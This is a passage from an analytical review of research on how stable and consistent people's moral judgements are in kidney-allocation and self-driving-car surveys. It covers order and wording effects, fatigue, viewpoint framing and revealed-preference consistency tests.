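Models of different people agree on three quarters of the pairs of patients, presumably because most people favour the same patient in many of them. Models of the fixed rule agree more often, but not always, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. Models of the same person agree more often than models of different people, but their rate is closer to that of different people than to that of the fixed rule. Boerstler and colleagues inferred from the gap between the same-person and fixed-rule rates that people change their decision rule between sessions.

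The inference does not hold as it stands, because the artificial respondent never makes errors. A real participant with constant weights might sometimes pick the patient she favours less. The two models would then be trained on different errors as well as different pairs, so they would agree less often.

A rough calculation suggests that a little noise would be enough to explain the gap. The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes are independent. If each model matches the person's true rule on 94% of pairs, the two agree with each other about 89% of the time (0.94² + 0.06²), close to the figure for the artificial rule. If each matches it on only 89% of pairs, they agree about 80% of the time. Participants' slips would therefore explain the whole gap if they lowered each model's accuracy by five percentage points, which is plausible given how often participants departed from their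 dominant answers on contested pairs. A fairer baseline would be an artificial respondent with fixed weights that slips as often as the real participant does.

People may also follow a fixed procedure that is hard for a model to learn. One person in the interviews by Keswani and colleagues gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. Others ignored a feature when the patients differed little on it, or treated one dependent the same as two. A model that gives each feature a single weight averages over these rules, and the average depends on which pairs appear in a session. Two sessions can then produce different weights even if the person decided the same way in both.

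The larger survey offers a better test because the time between sessions varied. Keswani and colleagues compared each participant's session models on 10,000 random pairs and corrected the agreement for chance, much as kappa does. If weights and the rate of slips stay constant, models from sessions a week apart should agree as well as models from sessions two days apart. They agreed slightly less. The correlation between model stability and the time between sessions was −0.12, which is very weak but too large to be chance in a sample of this size. This is some evidence that people's priorities drifted, but the correlation could also arise if participants grew more careless as the survey went on, or if those who waited longer between sessions were less careful to begin with.

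The most direct evidence comes from the interviews, in which 4 of the 20 participants changed their opinion about whether a feature should count. One of them had said that work hours shouldn't matter, but on reaching a contested pair began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. So some people revise how they decide, even within a single conversation. However, the interviewers had asked participants to explain themselves, which may have prompted the revisions. The surveys didn't ask for reasons until the end, so people may have changed their approach less often there.

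### Four groups of respondents

Keswani and colleagues suspected that different people change in different ways. They divided their 404 participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability, which gave four groups:

| Responses | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with the simplest models and relied more and more on their most important feature |
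| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more complex models, then relied more on their most important feature and less on the next |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features throughout, with large shifts in the weights |

"Stable" here means only more stable than the typical participant. The two measures were positively correlated (0.65), which is why three quarters of the participants are in the first and last rows. Random slips would produce such a correlation, since they lower response stability and make the models less accurate.

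The close-call explanation best fits the 55 people with unstable responses and stable models. They seem to have had settled priorities, but enough of them that many pairs were nearly tied. The 49 people with stable responses and unstable models most likely stopped paying attention to minor features that had rarely decided their choices, which changed their models without changing their answers to the repeated pairs.

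The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are the hardest to interpret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants kept revising how important each feature was to them, or answered more randomly than the others. They report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change in a participant's weights. But this total includes the changes from every session so far and can never fall, so a high correlation is to be expected. These people were also in the group because their models disagreed, so large changes in their weights are unsurprising. Someone who answered entirely at random would probably be in this group too.

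This group answered faster than the 55 people whose responses were unstable but whose models stayed stable. That suggests haste or boredom affected some of the group, even though slower answers were the unstable ones in the survey as a whole. But in three out of four tests, models trained on one session predicted this group's answers less and less accurately as the survey went on. People answering at random would be equally unpredictable throughout. Either these participants' priorities drifted or their answers became more careless with time, and the group may well contain people of both kinds.

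### Fatigue or learning

Nearly half of the participants, the 196 with stable responses, moved toward simpler models over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Tired people may save effort by looking only at the feature they care about most. Alternatively, people may begin without a clear view, try out several considerations and discover through practice which one matters to them. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. In both cases the leading feature gains weight and the others lose it, so the fitted models look the same.

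Researchers who run choice experiments sometimes look for fatigue or learning by repeating early questions later in the survey. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling*, a Finnish study, used eight tasks, the last four of which repeated the first four. The researchers reasoned that fatigue would make the later choices less consistent and learning would make them more consistent.

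That test would not work well for the kidney surveys, because the kind of fatigue that Keswani and colleagues have in mind could make people more consistent. If the patients differ in years of life gained, a tired participant who looks only at that number will give the same answer every time, which would look like the result of learning.

Evidence from other surveys is also inconclusive. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a study of beef buyers in Sweden, cites a review of five data sets that found no sign of fatigue, and other work that found people learn to draw finer distinctions as they go. Such learning would make a person's model more complex, so practice does not always lead to simplification. In *Balancing the rota*, a survey of nurses' preferences for shift patterns, the dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger over 12 tasks, while preferences about night work and pay stayed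 much the same. The researchers could not tell whether the nurses' preferences had sharpened, whether they were tired or whether they were answering strategically. The beef buyers had only 22 tasks, while a kidney participant who completed every session had 300, so the absence of fatigue in shorter surveys is weak evidence that the kidney participants did not tire.

Participants had about 45 hours on average between kidney sessions, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off by the next one. If tiredness caused the changes, the other features should have regained some of their weight after the break, whereas there would be no such rebound if people had learned what mattered to them. Researchers could check by comparing the end of each session with the start of the next. Boredom with the whole survey would be harder to rule out, because it can build up over days, but giving some participants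 much shorter sessions would help.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Most of the kidney evidence is correlational. The researchers recorded how long people took, how close their scores were and how many features they used, but did not assign any of these to participants. Keswani and colleagues chose how much the features conflicted, but only in six pairs, which also differed in other ways.

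A stronger experiment would first use one session to estimate each participant's weights. The researchers could then build pairs for each participant with a small or large gap between the scores and few or many differing features. They would assign a time limit at random and show every pair several times. If close calls are the main cause, people should be least stable on the small gaps, whatever the time limit or number of features. Eye-tracking could show whether longer lists lead people to skip some of the facts. *Lost in the crowd?* used eye-tracking this way in a choice experiment that varied the number of features.

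Researchers could distinguish random slips from changed priorities by comparing answers to dilemmas repeated on the same day with answers to dilemmas repeated on different days. Slips alone should change answers as often within a session as between sessions, whereas a person who revises her priorities overnight should change more answers between sessions. Keswani and colleagues could make this comparison with their existing data, because they showed each of the six repeated pairs twice in every session.

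## Do the order and wording of the questions change the answers?

Order and wording can change people's answers to moral dilemmas, and in one small experiment the order alone turned majority approval into majority disapproval. Order matters most when people judge several similar cases in a row and start with one that most of them find unacceptable. Most of this evidence comes from stories about runaway trolleys, and researchers have tested order much less in dilemmas about machines.

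### Four kinds of order

Researchers can vary the order of the dilemmas, the position of the two options on the screen, the order of the features that describe them, and whether people analyse a case before or after they judge it. In the repeated kidney surveys, both teams shuffled the positions of the options and the order of the features. Because most of the pairs were random, a repeated pair also followed different pairs each time. Any effect of these changes is part of the instability the teams measured. Explaining could not have affected the choices, because the teams asked for reasons only at the end.

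The kidney results limit how many people could have chosen by position alone. When the positions are shuffled, someone who always picks the patient on the left gives effectively random answers, and over 20 repetitions random answers differ from the more common answer about 41% of the time. Average instability on the contested pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study was about 14%, so at most about a third of the participants could have been choosing by position, and that many only if everyone else never changed an answer.

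The order of facts within a case can also change people's answers. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* varied whether participants learned first about a person's intention or about the harm the person caused, and whether they judged wrongness or punishment first. It reports recency effects, in which later information counts for more, and transfer effects, in which one judgment influences the next. Recency effects are probably weaker in a kidney survey because it shows all the features at once.

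Analysing a case before judging it made no measurable difference to people's verdicts in a study of queue-jumping. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 people whether it was acceptable to cut in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. Participants also rated how much better or worse off everyone would be, and what would happen if everybody in that situation cut in line. Half gave these ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards. The order had no significant effect in any of 25 scenarios, and the team suggested that people already weigh such things when they decide. But each person saw only one of the three settings, so each scenario had roughly 50 people per order. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

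Shuffling the questions works only if the researcher controls their order. In some preference surveys, an algorithm picks each question based on the respondent's earlier answers, to learn their priorities from fewer questions. This is called active learning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that this method assumes the order of the questions does not affect the answers. If it does, an early answer could influence later ones both directly and through the questions the algorithm selects.

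### Starting with the least acceptable case

The main experiments on the order in which people see whole dilemmas use two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a footbridge into its path. People tend to approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the person.

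Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, gave 50 people five versions of the trolley problem. In each version, saving three workers would kill one person. Participants rated whether an employee at the scene should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). Half started with Switch and ended with Push, with three intermediate versions between them, and the other half saw the versions in reverse order. In a pilot study, 100 students had each judged a single version, which gives a baseline for answers given without seeing an earlier case.

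| Average rating | Judged alone | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Intermediate version closest to Push | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Middle version | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Intermediate version closest to Switch | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave roughly the same ratings as students who had seen only one case, but people who started with Push gave much lower ratings to all the later cases. When they reached Switch, 17 of the 25 disapproved of acting, compared with 8 of the 25 who saw Switch first. The average rating of Push was the same in both orders.

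The small steps between versions probably made this effect unusually large, as Wiegmann and colleagues suggest. In an earlier experiment that they review, Lanteri and colleagues showed people only Switch and Push. When Switch came first, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley, compared with 78% when it came second. Just under half accepted pushing, whichever case came first. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, also found effects of order and wording, but noted that these were not always large and did not always appear.

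Knowing the dilemmas well does not seem to prevent order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. They then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), for which they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor into the trolley's path.

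Switch received an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Order also affected how many people gave Switch and Push the same rating, with 24% doing so when Switch came first and 45% when Push did.

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these problems. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same rating when the questions came in one order, and 56% did in the other. The shift was larger than among other philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance.

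These results give less reason to expect doctors to give steadier answers than the public about who should get a kidney, unless the doctors follow a fixed allocation rule.

### Why an early "no" carries over more than an early "yes"

Wiegmann and colleagues looked at individual answers to see where the one-sided pattern came from. Of the 20 people who began by disapproving of Push, only three changed to approval at any point in the sequence. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push.

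The team's tentative explanation is that people feel a need to justify a prohibition but seldom a permission. Someone who rejects pushing may therefore settle on a principle such as "You must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out diverting the trolley, whereas someone who approves of diverting it may never form a principle to apply to pushing. Strong emotion may add to the effect by making the verdict on Push hard to change and the principle behind it more compelling.

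The larger study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman shows that an early "yes" can carry over too, but less strongly. People rated Push and Drop as slightly less bad when they had just considered Switch. The average rating for Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it followed Switch, and the average for Drop fell from 4.8 to 4.3. Wiegmann and colleagues had only 25 people in each order, too few to detect a shift as small as the one for Push.

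One possible explanation for order effects is that people notice the similarity between two cases and revise one verdict to treat like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, doubt that order effects are good evidence for this, because other explanations also fit. People may treat the first case as new evidence about the second, or the first case may draw their attention to a causal structure that they then see in the second.

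How to interpret the answers depends on which explanation is right. If people are reasoning their way to consistency, the later answer may be the better considered one, and discarding it would lose useful information. If the first case merely directs their attention, answers given in one order are no better a guide to what they think than answers given in the other.

### How many individuals change their answers?

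Most experiments on order and wording give each version to a different group. The difference between the groups shows the net effect, but not how many people would have answered differently. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, 68% disapproved of Switch in one order and 32% in the other. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36% of people would have given a different verdict in the other order. The share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With 25 people per group, the 36% is uncertain by about 26 points either way.

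The same problem affects averages on a scale. Rehren and Blunden note that the average rating of Switch moved by only half a point on a seven-point scale in the 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, and they call such effects rather small. But everyone could have become slightly more critical, or one person in eight could have made a large change of four points while the rest didn't change at all.

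Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), argue for this reason that comparisons between groups cannot accurately show the extent of these effects. They gave the same people different versions of the same cases, covering four types of framing effect. Such a study also needs a baseline, because people change some of their answers even when the questions stay the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's later study of sacrificial dilemmas kept each person's question order the same in the first two rounds, and 14% of the verdicts still switched sides. Only a higher rate of reversals would be evidence of an order effect.

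In the main study of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people used a six-point scale to rate five pairs of cases that were morally equivalent but described differently. They gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of the pairs. The average gap across all pairs was about one point, so many of these inconsistencies were small. Ordinary variation could explain a good part of them, since 49% of ratings in the sacrificial dilemmas changed by at least one point when people saw the same case a week later.

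Participants in the 2026 study then judged the cases again. They reduced 63% of their inconsistencies, including 46% that they removed entirely, while 30% stayed the same and 7% grew. People who saw both cases on one screen reduced 68% of their inconsistencies, compared with 56% for people who again saw the cases one at a time. Showing participants their earlier answers and asking whether these were consistent had no clear further effect. Many people evidently want to treat equivalent cases alike once they notice the equivalence, though nearly half of the inconsistencies did not disappear completely even when the cases were side by side.

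Seeing two cases together can also reverse which one people judge to be worse. In the six studies of *Moral preference reversals*, with 719 participants in total, people who rated acts separately considered it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When people saw both acts together, the ranking reversed. The reversal appeared both between groups and within individuals. Perhaps the number of lives saved is easier to judge when there is another number to compare it with. Pairwise comparisons always present the options together, so a machine trained on them could favour acts that the same people would rate as worse if they saw each act separately.

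Order matters less for group averages. The Moral Machine team checked whether its results depended on a dilemma's place in the session or on which side of the screen an outcome appeared, and reported that the averages were robust to both. This check can't show whether individual users would have made the same choices in another order.

### Lives saved or lives lost

Describing the same outcome differently can also change the answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to choose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the question described the outcomes as deaths, but only 32% did when it described them as lives saved. The wording affected the other academics about as much, with 83% and 43% taking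 the gamble.

A difference of 47 points is larger than usual. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on how positive and negative wording affects moral judgments. In comparisons between groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results over null ones. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.22 means that about 59% of people in one group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, an experiment with 1,040 people, found no significant effect of framing on choices in the trolley dilemma.

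Researchers also word moral questions differently, asking for example whether an act is wrong, permissible or appropriate, and often treat these terms as synonyms. According to *It's not right but it's permitted*, earlier studies disagree about whether the choice of term affects the answers. A respondent can find both options acceptable and still prefer one, so a survey that uses "What should the car do?" measures something different from one that uses "Is it acceptable for the car to swerve?"

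### Passenger, pedestrian or voter

Surveys about self-driving cars can have respondents answer as someone inside the car, as someone on the road or as a citizen setting a rule. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (Zackova and Romportl, 2018) compared two of these viewpoints in an online survey of Czech speakers that ran from June 2015 to April 2016. In both versions, a car on a mountain road must either run over a person who has fallen in its path or crash and kill its occupant. One group imagined sitting in the car, while the other imagined voting on how such cars should behave.

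People who imagined themselves as passengers chose to kill the pedestrian in 73.3% of cases, compared with 79.7% for those who imagined themselves as voters. This difference could easily be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if people protected themselves. But the groups had only 176 and 187 members, so the data are compatible with anything from passengers choosing to kill the pedestrian two percentage points more often than voters to 15 points less often.

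The viewpoint may have affected women and men differently. Among participants who imagined being passengers, 35% of women and 21% of men chose to sacrifice themselves. Among those who imagined being voters, 18% of women and 22% of men chose to sacrifice the occupant. Zackova and Romportl also found a few links between personality and the passengers' choices but none for the voters. They recommend the voting version as less biased. The evidence for this is thin, because the gender difference among passengers narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and the team tested many personality traits, some of which would show a link by chance.

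Everyone in Zackova and Romportl's survey answered two trolley problems, Switch and Push, before the car dilemma. Their answers to the trolley problems did not predict their answers about the car, so an early verdict against pushing does not seem to have carried over. This fits Wiegmann and colleagues' view that verdicts transfer mainly between cases that seem alike, but it is only indirect evidence because the survey did not vary the order of the questions.

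Other work has found that viewpoint does matter. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which people tended to protect whoever's perspective the question emphasised. For example, participants were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian when they took the passenger's perspective. A car maker that surveyed its customers as passengers could therefore get different weights from a city that surveyed the same people as pedestrians.

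The language of a survey may also matter. Zackova and Romportl cite an experiment by Costa and colleagues in which people more often chose to save the greater number when they read a trolley dilemma in a foreign language they understood. International surveys that many people answer in a second language could overstate support for that option.

### Advice from a machine

Advice or feedback may also change respondents' answers. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people random feedback on their decisions about who should receive a kidney, presented as coming from an AI. They found some evidence that it influenced people's later judgments. The effects differed when the feedback was presented as coming from human experts.

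Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested how real chatbot answers affect moral judgments in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. An early version of ChatGPT had argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. Participants read one of these answers before judging a trolley dilemma, and their verdicts tended to follow the advice, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. They also underestimated how much it had influenced them.

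Both experiments predate current AI systems, so the size of the effects may be different now. They also compared groups, so they do not show how many individuals would have answered differently without the advice. A person who changes her answer because the advice contains a good argument has not necessarily become less reliable, but random feedback gives her no such reason to change. A hospital that wants its staff's own views should therefore collect their answers before showing them a program's recommendation.

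## Do people's answers contradict one another?

People contradict themselves in moral dilemmas less often than their changing answers would suggest. Many approve of self-driving cars that they would not buy, which is consistent because judging what is moral is different from deciding what to buy. In one study, more than 70% of people made 21 linked choices in one sitting without contradicting themselves. Some contradictions are still likely in decisions about who should receive a kidney, because some sensible ways of comparing two patients can fail to give a consistent ranking of three.

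Strictly speaking, a person's answers contradict one another only if they are answers to the same question and no single ranking of the options could produce them all. What is right, what someone wants for herself and what the law should require are separate questions, even when they concern the same car. Someone can admire people who donate a kidney to a stranger without donating one herself. A changed answer isn't necessarily a contradiction either, because the person may rank the two options equally.

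### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys of US residents for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

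Three of the later surveys set this moral judgement beside other questions. The figures below are medians out of 100 unless stated otherwise.

| Participants | Morality of sacrificing the passengers | Answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 259 | Average of 54–66 (95% confidence interval), with a family member also in the car | Likelihood of buying: 19 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
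| 267 | 50 | 50 as a car for other people, 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | 70 | Average support for a law requiring the sacrifice was below 50 in every scenario |

The inconsistency is clearest in the survey of 267 people, who divided 100 points among several car programs according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. The program that kills its passenger to save ten people scored equally well on morality and for use in other people's cars, and scored lower only when participants considered buying it themselves.

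These preferences fit a single self-interested ranking. A person is safest if other people's cars spare pedestrians and her own car protects her. But if everyone buys on that basis, all cars protect their passengers and more people die, which is why Bonnefon and colleagues call the situation a social dilemma.

The answers about regulation are harder to explain by self-interest, because someone who would be safer if every car minimised deaths has a reason to support a law requiring it. Yet in the sixth survey, with 393 participants, the median likelihood of buying a car was 21 under such a law and 59 without it. People can still oppose the law without contradicting themselves. They may think the state should not compel an act even if it is moral, or they may expect to spend more time riding in cars than walking near them.

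In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on these surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) argue that participants saw only part of the situation. Some scenarios asked them to imagine riding in the car, although a car buyer is also a pedestrian. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik later found that the gap between moral judgements and buying disappeared when participants had access to both perspectives.

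That result suggests that the gap depends on how researchers describe the situation rather than reflecting a fixed conflict in people's values. But the fuller description may have made participants care more about pedestrians, rather than correcting a mistake about their own interests. A buyer's own car does almost nothing to protect her when she is on foot, because the cars that might hit her are other people's.

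Another way to bring the two questions together is to make the same choice serve self-interest and save more lives. *Moral Decision Making* describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which participants had a one-in-ten chance of dying if the car swerved and a nine-in-ten chance if it stayed on course. Participants had instructions to answer selfishly. A selfish person and a person who wants to minimise deaths would both choose to swerve, so the answers cannot show which motive people acted on.

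Self-interest may influence moral judgements less than it influences purchases. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* notes that most participants in Frank and colleagues' work favoured sacrificing the passenger to save the pedestrian, even when they took the passenger's perspective.

### How many individuals give different answers?

Medians cannot show how many individuals approved of a car they would not buy. A Chinese survey allows a count. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people whether they would design a car that sacrifices one person to save five, and whether they would buy it. About 56% would design it and 44% would buy it. Combined with Sui's test of the link between the two answers, these percentages imply the following numbers of people:

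| | Would buy it | Would not buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Would design it | 181 | 75 |
| Would not design it | 22 | 182 |

When asked whether they would design a car that minimises deaths and whether they would buy one, 79% of participants gave the same answer to both questions, and only 16% would design it but not buy it. They also had no strong preference for owning a protective car, since about 42% would buy one that always puts its owner first, slightly fewer than would buy the one that minimises deaths.

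Another pair of answers in Sui's survey looks more like a contradiction. The most popular program, a mixed one that 84% would design, protects the passenger against any number of pedestrians but saves the larger group when only pedestrians are at risk. At least 182 of the 460 participants must have agreed to design both this car and the one that sacrifices its passenger to save five, although the two programs require opposite actions in the same crash. These people contradicted themselves if "yes" meant "this is the best design", but not if it meant "I could accept this design". Designers who want a ranking therefore need to ask people to choose between programs. When Sui did so at the end of the survey, 69% chose to buy the mixed program.

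### Circular choices

The simplest contradiction within one question is a circle, such as choosing patient B over A, A over C, and C over B. Even a person who has a ranking can produce one through occasional slips. Suppose a respondent's scores are 1.7 for patient A, 2.0 for B and 0.8 for C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she would give circular answers about 19% of the time if she saw each pair once. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would do so 25% of the time. One circle is therefore weak evidence that a person has no ranking.

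The kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues is suitable for counting circles because respondents compared all 28 pairs of eight patients. Eight patients form 56 groups of three. A respondent who followed one ranking without slips would produce no circles, while one who chose by coin toss would produce 14 on average. Keswani and colleagues do not report a count for their larger survey, where most pairs were random and the same patient would rarely have appeared in two different pairs.

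When options differ in quantity, researchers can find contradictions even if the same option never appears twice. Economists test for them with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of choices, that she considers one option at least as good as another, GARP requires that none of her choices show that she considers the second option better.

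For example, someone might make these three choices between ways of ending a war, with all lives in millions:

| Choice | Option she picks | Option she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: 4 civilians spared, 1 soldier saved | 2 civilians spared, 4 soldiers saved |
| 2 | Q: 2 civilians spared, 3 soldiers saved | R: 1 civilian spared, 5 soldiers saved |
| 3 | R: 1 civilian spared, 5 soldiers saved | 4 civilians spared, 2 soldiers saved |

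If she always considers it better to save more lives, her three choices contradict one another. The option she rejects in choice 1 is better than Q, since it spares as many civilians and saves more soldiers, so she must consider P better than Q. Choice 2 shows that she considers Q at least as good as R. In choice 3 she rejects an option that is better than P, so she must consider R better than P. These preferences form a cycle, although P never appeared beside Q or R. Any two of her choices would have been compatible without the third.

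### A test with soldiers and civilians

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) applied GARP to the moral judgements of 1,745 US adults. Participants read about a country that is certain to win a war and can end it sooner by bombing enemy civilians, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers die without bombing, and sacrificing 4 million civilians saves almost all of those soldiers. Participants could usually choose a compromise between these extremes.

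Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged the same 21 again after a change in the story. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers. In the changed version, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. In half of the conditions, the changed version came first. The survey took about 15 minutes.

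A participant could violate GARP up to 152 times in each set of 21 answers. Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the version, never did. Guzmán and colleagues compared them with simulated respondents, with these results for the basic version:

| Respondents | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who chose any compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
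| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a randomly drawn participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: perfectly consistent except for one random answer | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The copied answers vary with the numbers as the participants' answers did on average, but they do not follow any one person's ranking, and they still contain dozens of contradictions. So a shared tendency to sacrifice more civilians when each death saves more soldiers cannot alone explain the participants' consistency.

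Anyone who always spared all the civilians, or always saved all the soldiers, was certain to pass GARP, and 367 participants gave the same extreme answer every time in both versions. The 59% pass rate among people who compromised is therefore a better measure of how well people balance two values.

Even someone who compromises may not have weighed the lives carefully. If the options formed an unbroken line, a person who always picked the midpoint would pass GARP, because the midpoint maximizes the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. Not everyone can have used this rule, since participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers. But simple rules like this could explain some of the consistency.

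The psychologist Joshua Greene disputes what the results reveal about the mind. He explains many moral dilemmas as conflicts between emotional reactions and deliberate reasoning, and argues that his theory does not rule out compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that his theory still cannot explain why the compromises were so consistent. They add that he did not dispute this consistency.

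The participants also seem steadier than people who face contested kidney pairs. Someone who departed from her usual answer 10 to 20% of the time would do so in two to four of 21 scenarios, and even one random answer usually causes a violation. But the tasks differ in that the war scenarios always involve the same two quantities and follow one another within minutes, so a participant can settle on a policy and keep applying it. She may also depart from it only by choosing a neighbouring option, which is less likely to cause a violation than a random answer.

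### What people say and what they choose

A person's choices can fit a ranking but conflict with the principles she describes. In 20 interviews about kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues asked participants which facts about patients should count, then showed them three pairs of patients. Most participants chose in line with what they had said. For example, most thought work hours were irrelevant and ignored them when choosing.

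When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of the participants who changed their opinions during the interviews reconsidered whether dependents should count. A revised principle will conflict with what the person said earlier, but the person may not hold both views at once. Two participants also gave reasons that seemed to conflict from one pair to the next. The team could not tell whether they had been inconsistent or had left some of their reasoning unsaid.

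One participant described a rule that could produce real contradictions. This person looked at years of life first and then at the number of dependents, but "only if the first factor is close." Suppose that someone uses this rule and treats any difference of less than five years as close:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 2 |
| E | 14 | 1 |
| F | 18 | 0 |

The differences in years between D and E and between E and F are small, so she decides by dependents and picks D over E and E over F. But D and F differ by eight years, so she picks F over D. Her choices form a cycle even though she followed her rule each time. A hospital with one kidney could not use her rule to choose among all three patients. The interviews could not reveal such a cycle, because each participant saw only three pairs, with different patients in each.

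Participants often confused how they had made their own choices with the policy they would recommend. Many thought that weighting features described their decisions well, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much more. A mismatch between their account and a statistical model therefore does not show that they misunderstood themselves.

The same problem affects the larger kidney survey. Keswani and colleagues asked people who completed all five sessions to rate and rank the eight features, and also let them describe their strategy in words. The team compared these reports with each feature's importance in a model fitted to the person's choices.

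People's ratings of how important each feature was differed most from the importance estimated by fitting a model to their choices among those whose repeated answers were most stable, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant. According to Keswani and colleagues, these people relied on few features but rated a larger number as important, while people with less stable answers used many features and said so.

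The rating scale may explain part of this gap. It ran from −3 to 3, and the team ignored the sign of each rating. Suppose one feature accounts for 80% of a person's fitted importance. If she rates that feature 3 and the other seven 1, it gets only 30% of the total. She has ordered the features sensibly, but her ratings on this scale understate how much more the first one matters.

The groups did not differ significantly in how far their ranks or written strategies departed from the fitted models. All the groups could have been wrong to a similar degree, so this comparison does not show that the reports were accurate. A feature can also be important to someone but seldom decide her choices, as when she cares about past crimes but always puts years of life first.

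### Coherent on one day and different on another

A person's answers can be coherent within each sitting but change between sittings if she applies one set of weights throughout the first and another throughout the second. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind works roughly this way. In their theory, a person faced with a dilemma unconsciously builds a temporary "rightness function" that scores each possible outcome, and she chooses the available outcome with the highest score. The function later fades from memory, and she builds another when the situation changes.

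They fitted such a function to the average answers. With one exponent rounded, it is:

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

Here c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians, from 0 to 1. In the scenario with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, the fitted weights would give these answers:

| Version of the story | α | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
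|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

The answers differ, but each set maximises its own function. Many individuals showed the same pattern. Of the 78% of participants who changed at least one judgement between the two versions, about half made no violations in either, and 86% made seven or fewer in both.

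This evidence doesn't show that the functions are temporary. Someone with one permanent function that gives less weight to volunteers' lives would still change her answers with the story. The changes also made moral sense, in that 69% of participants never shifted more harm onto a group that was less willing to take part. A respondent who changes her answer about kidney patients has no such reason, because the facts about the patients are the same.

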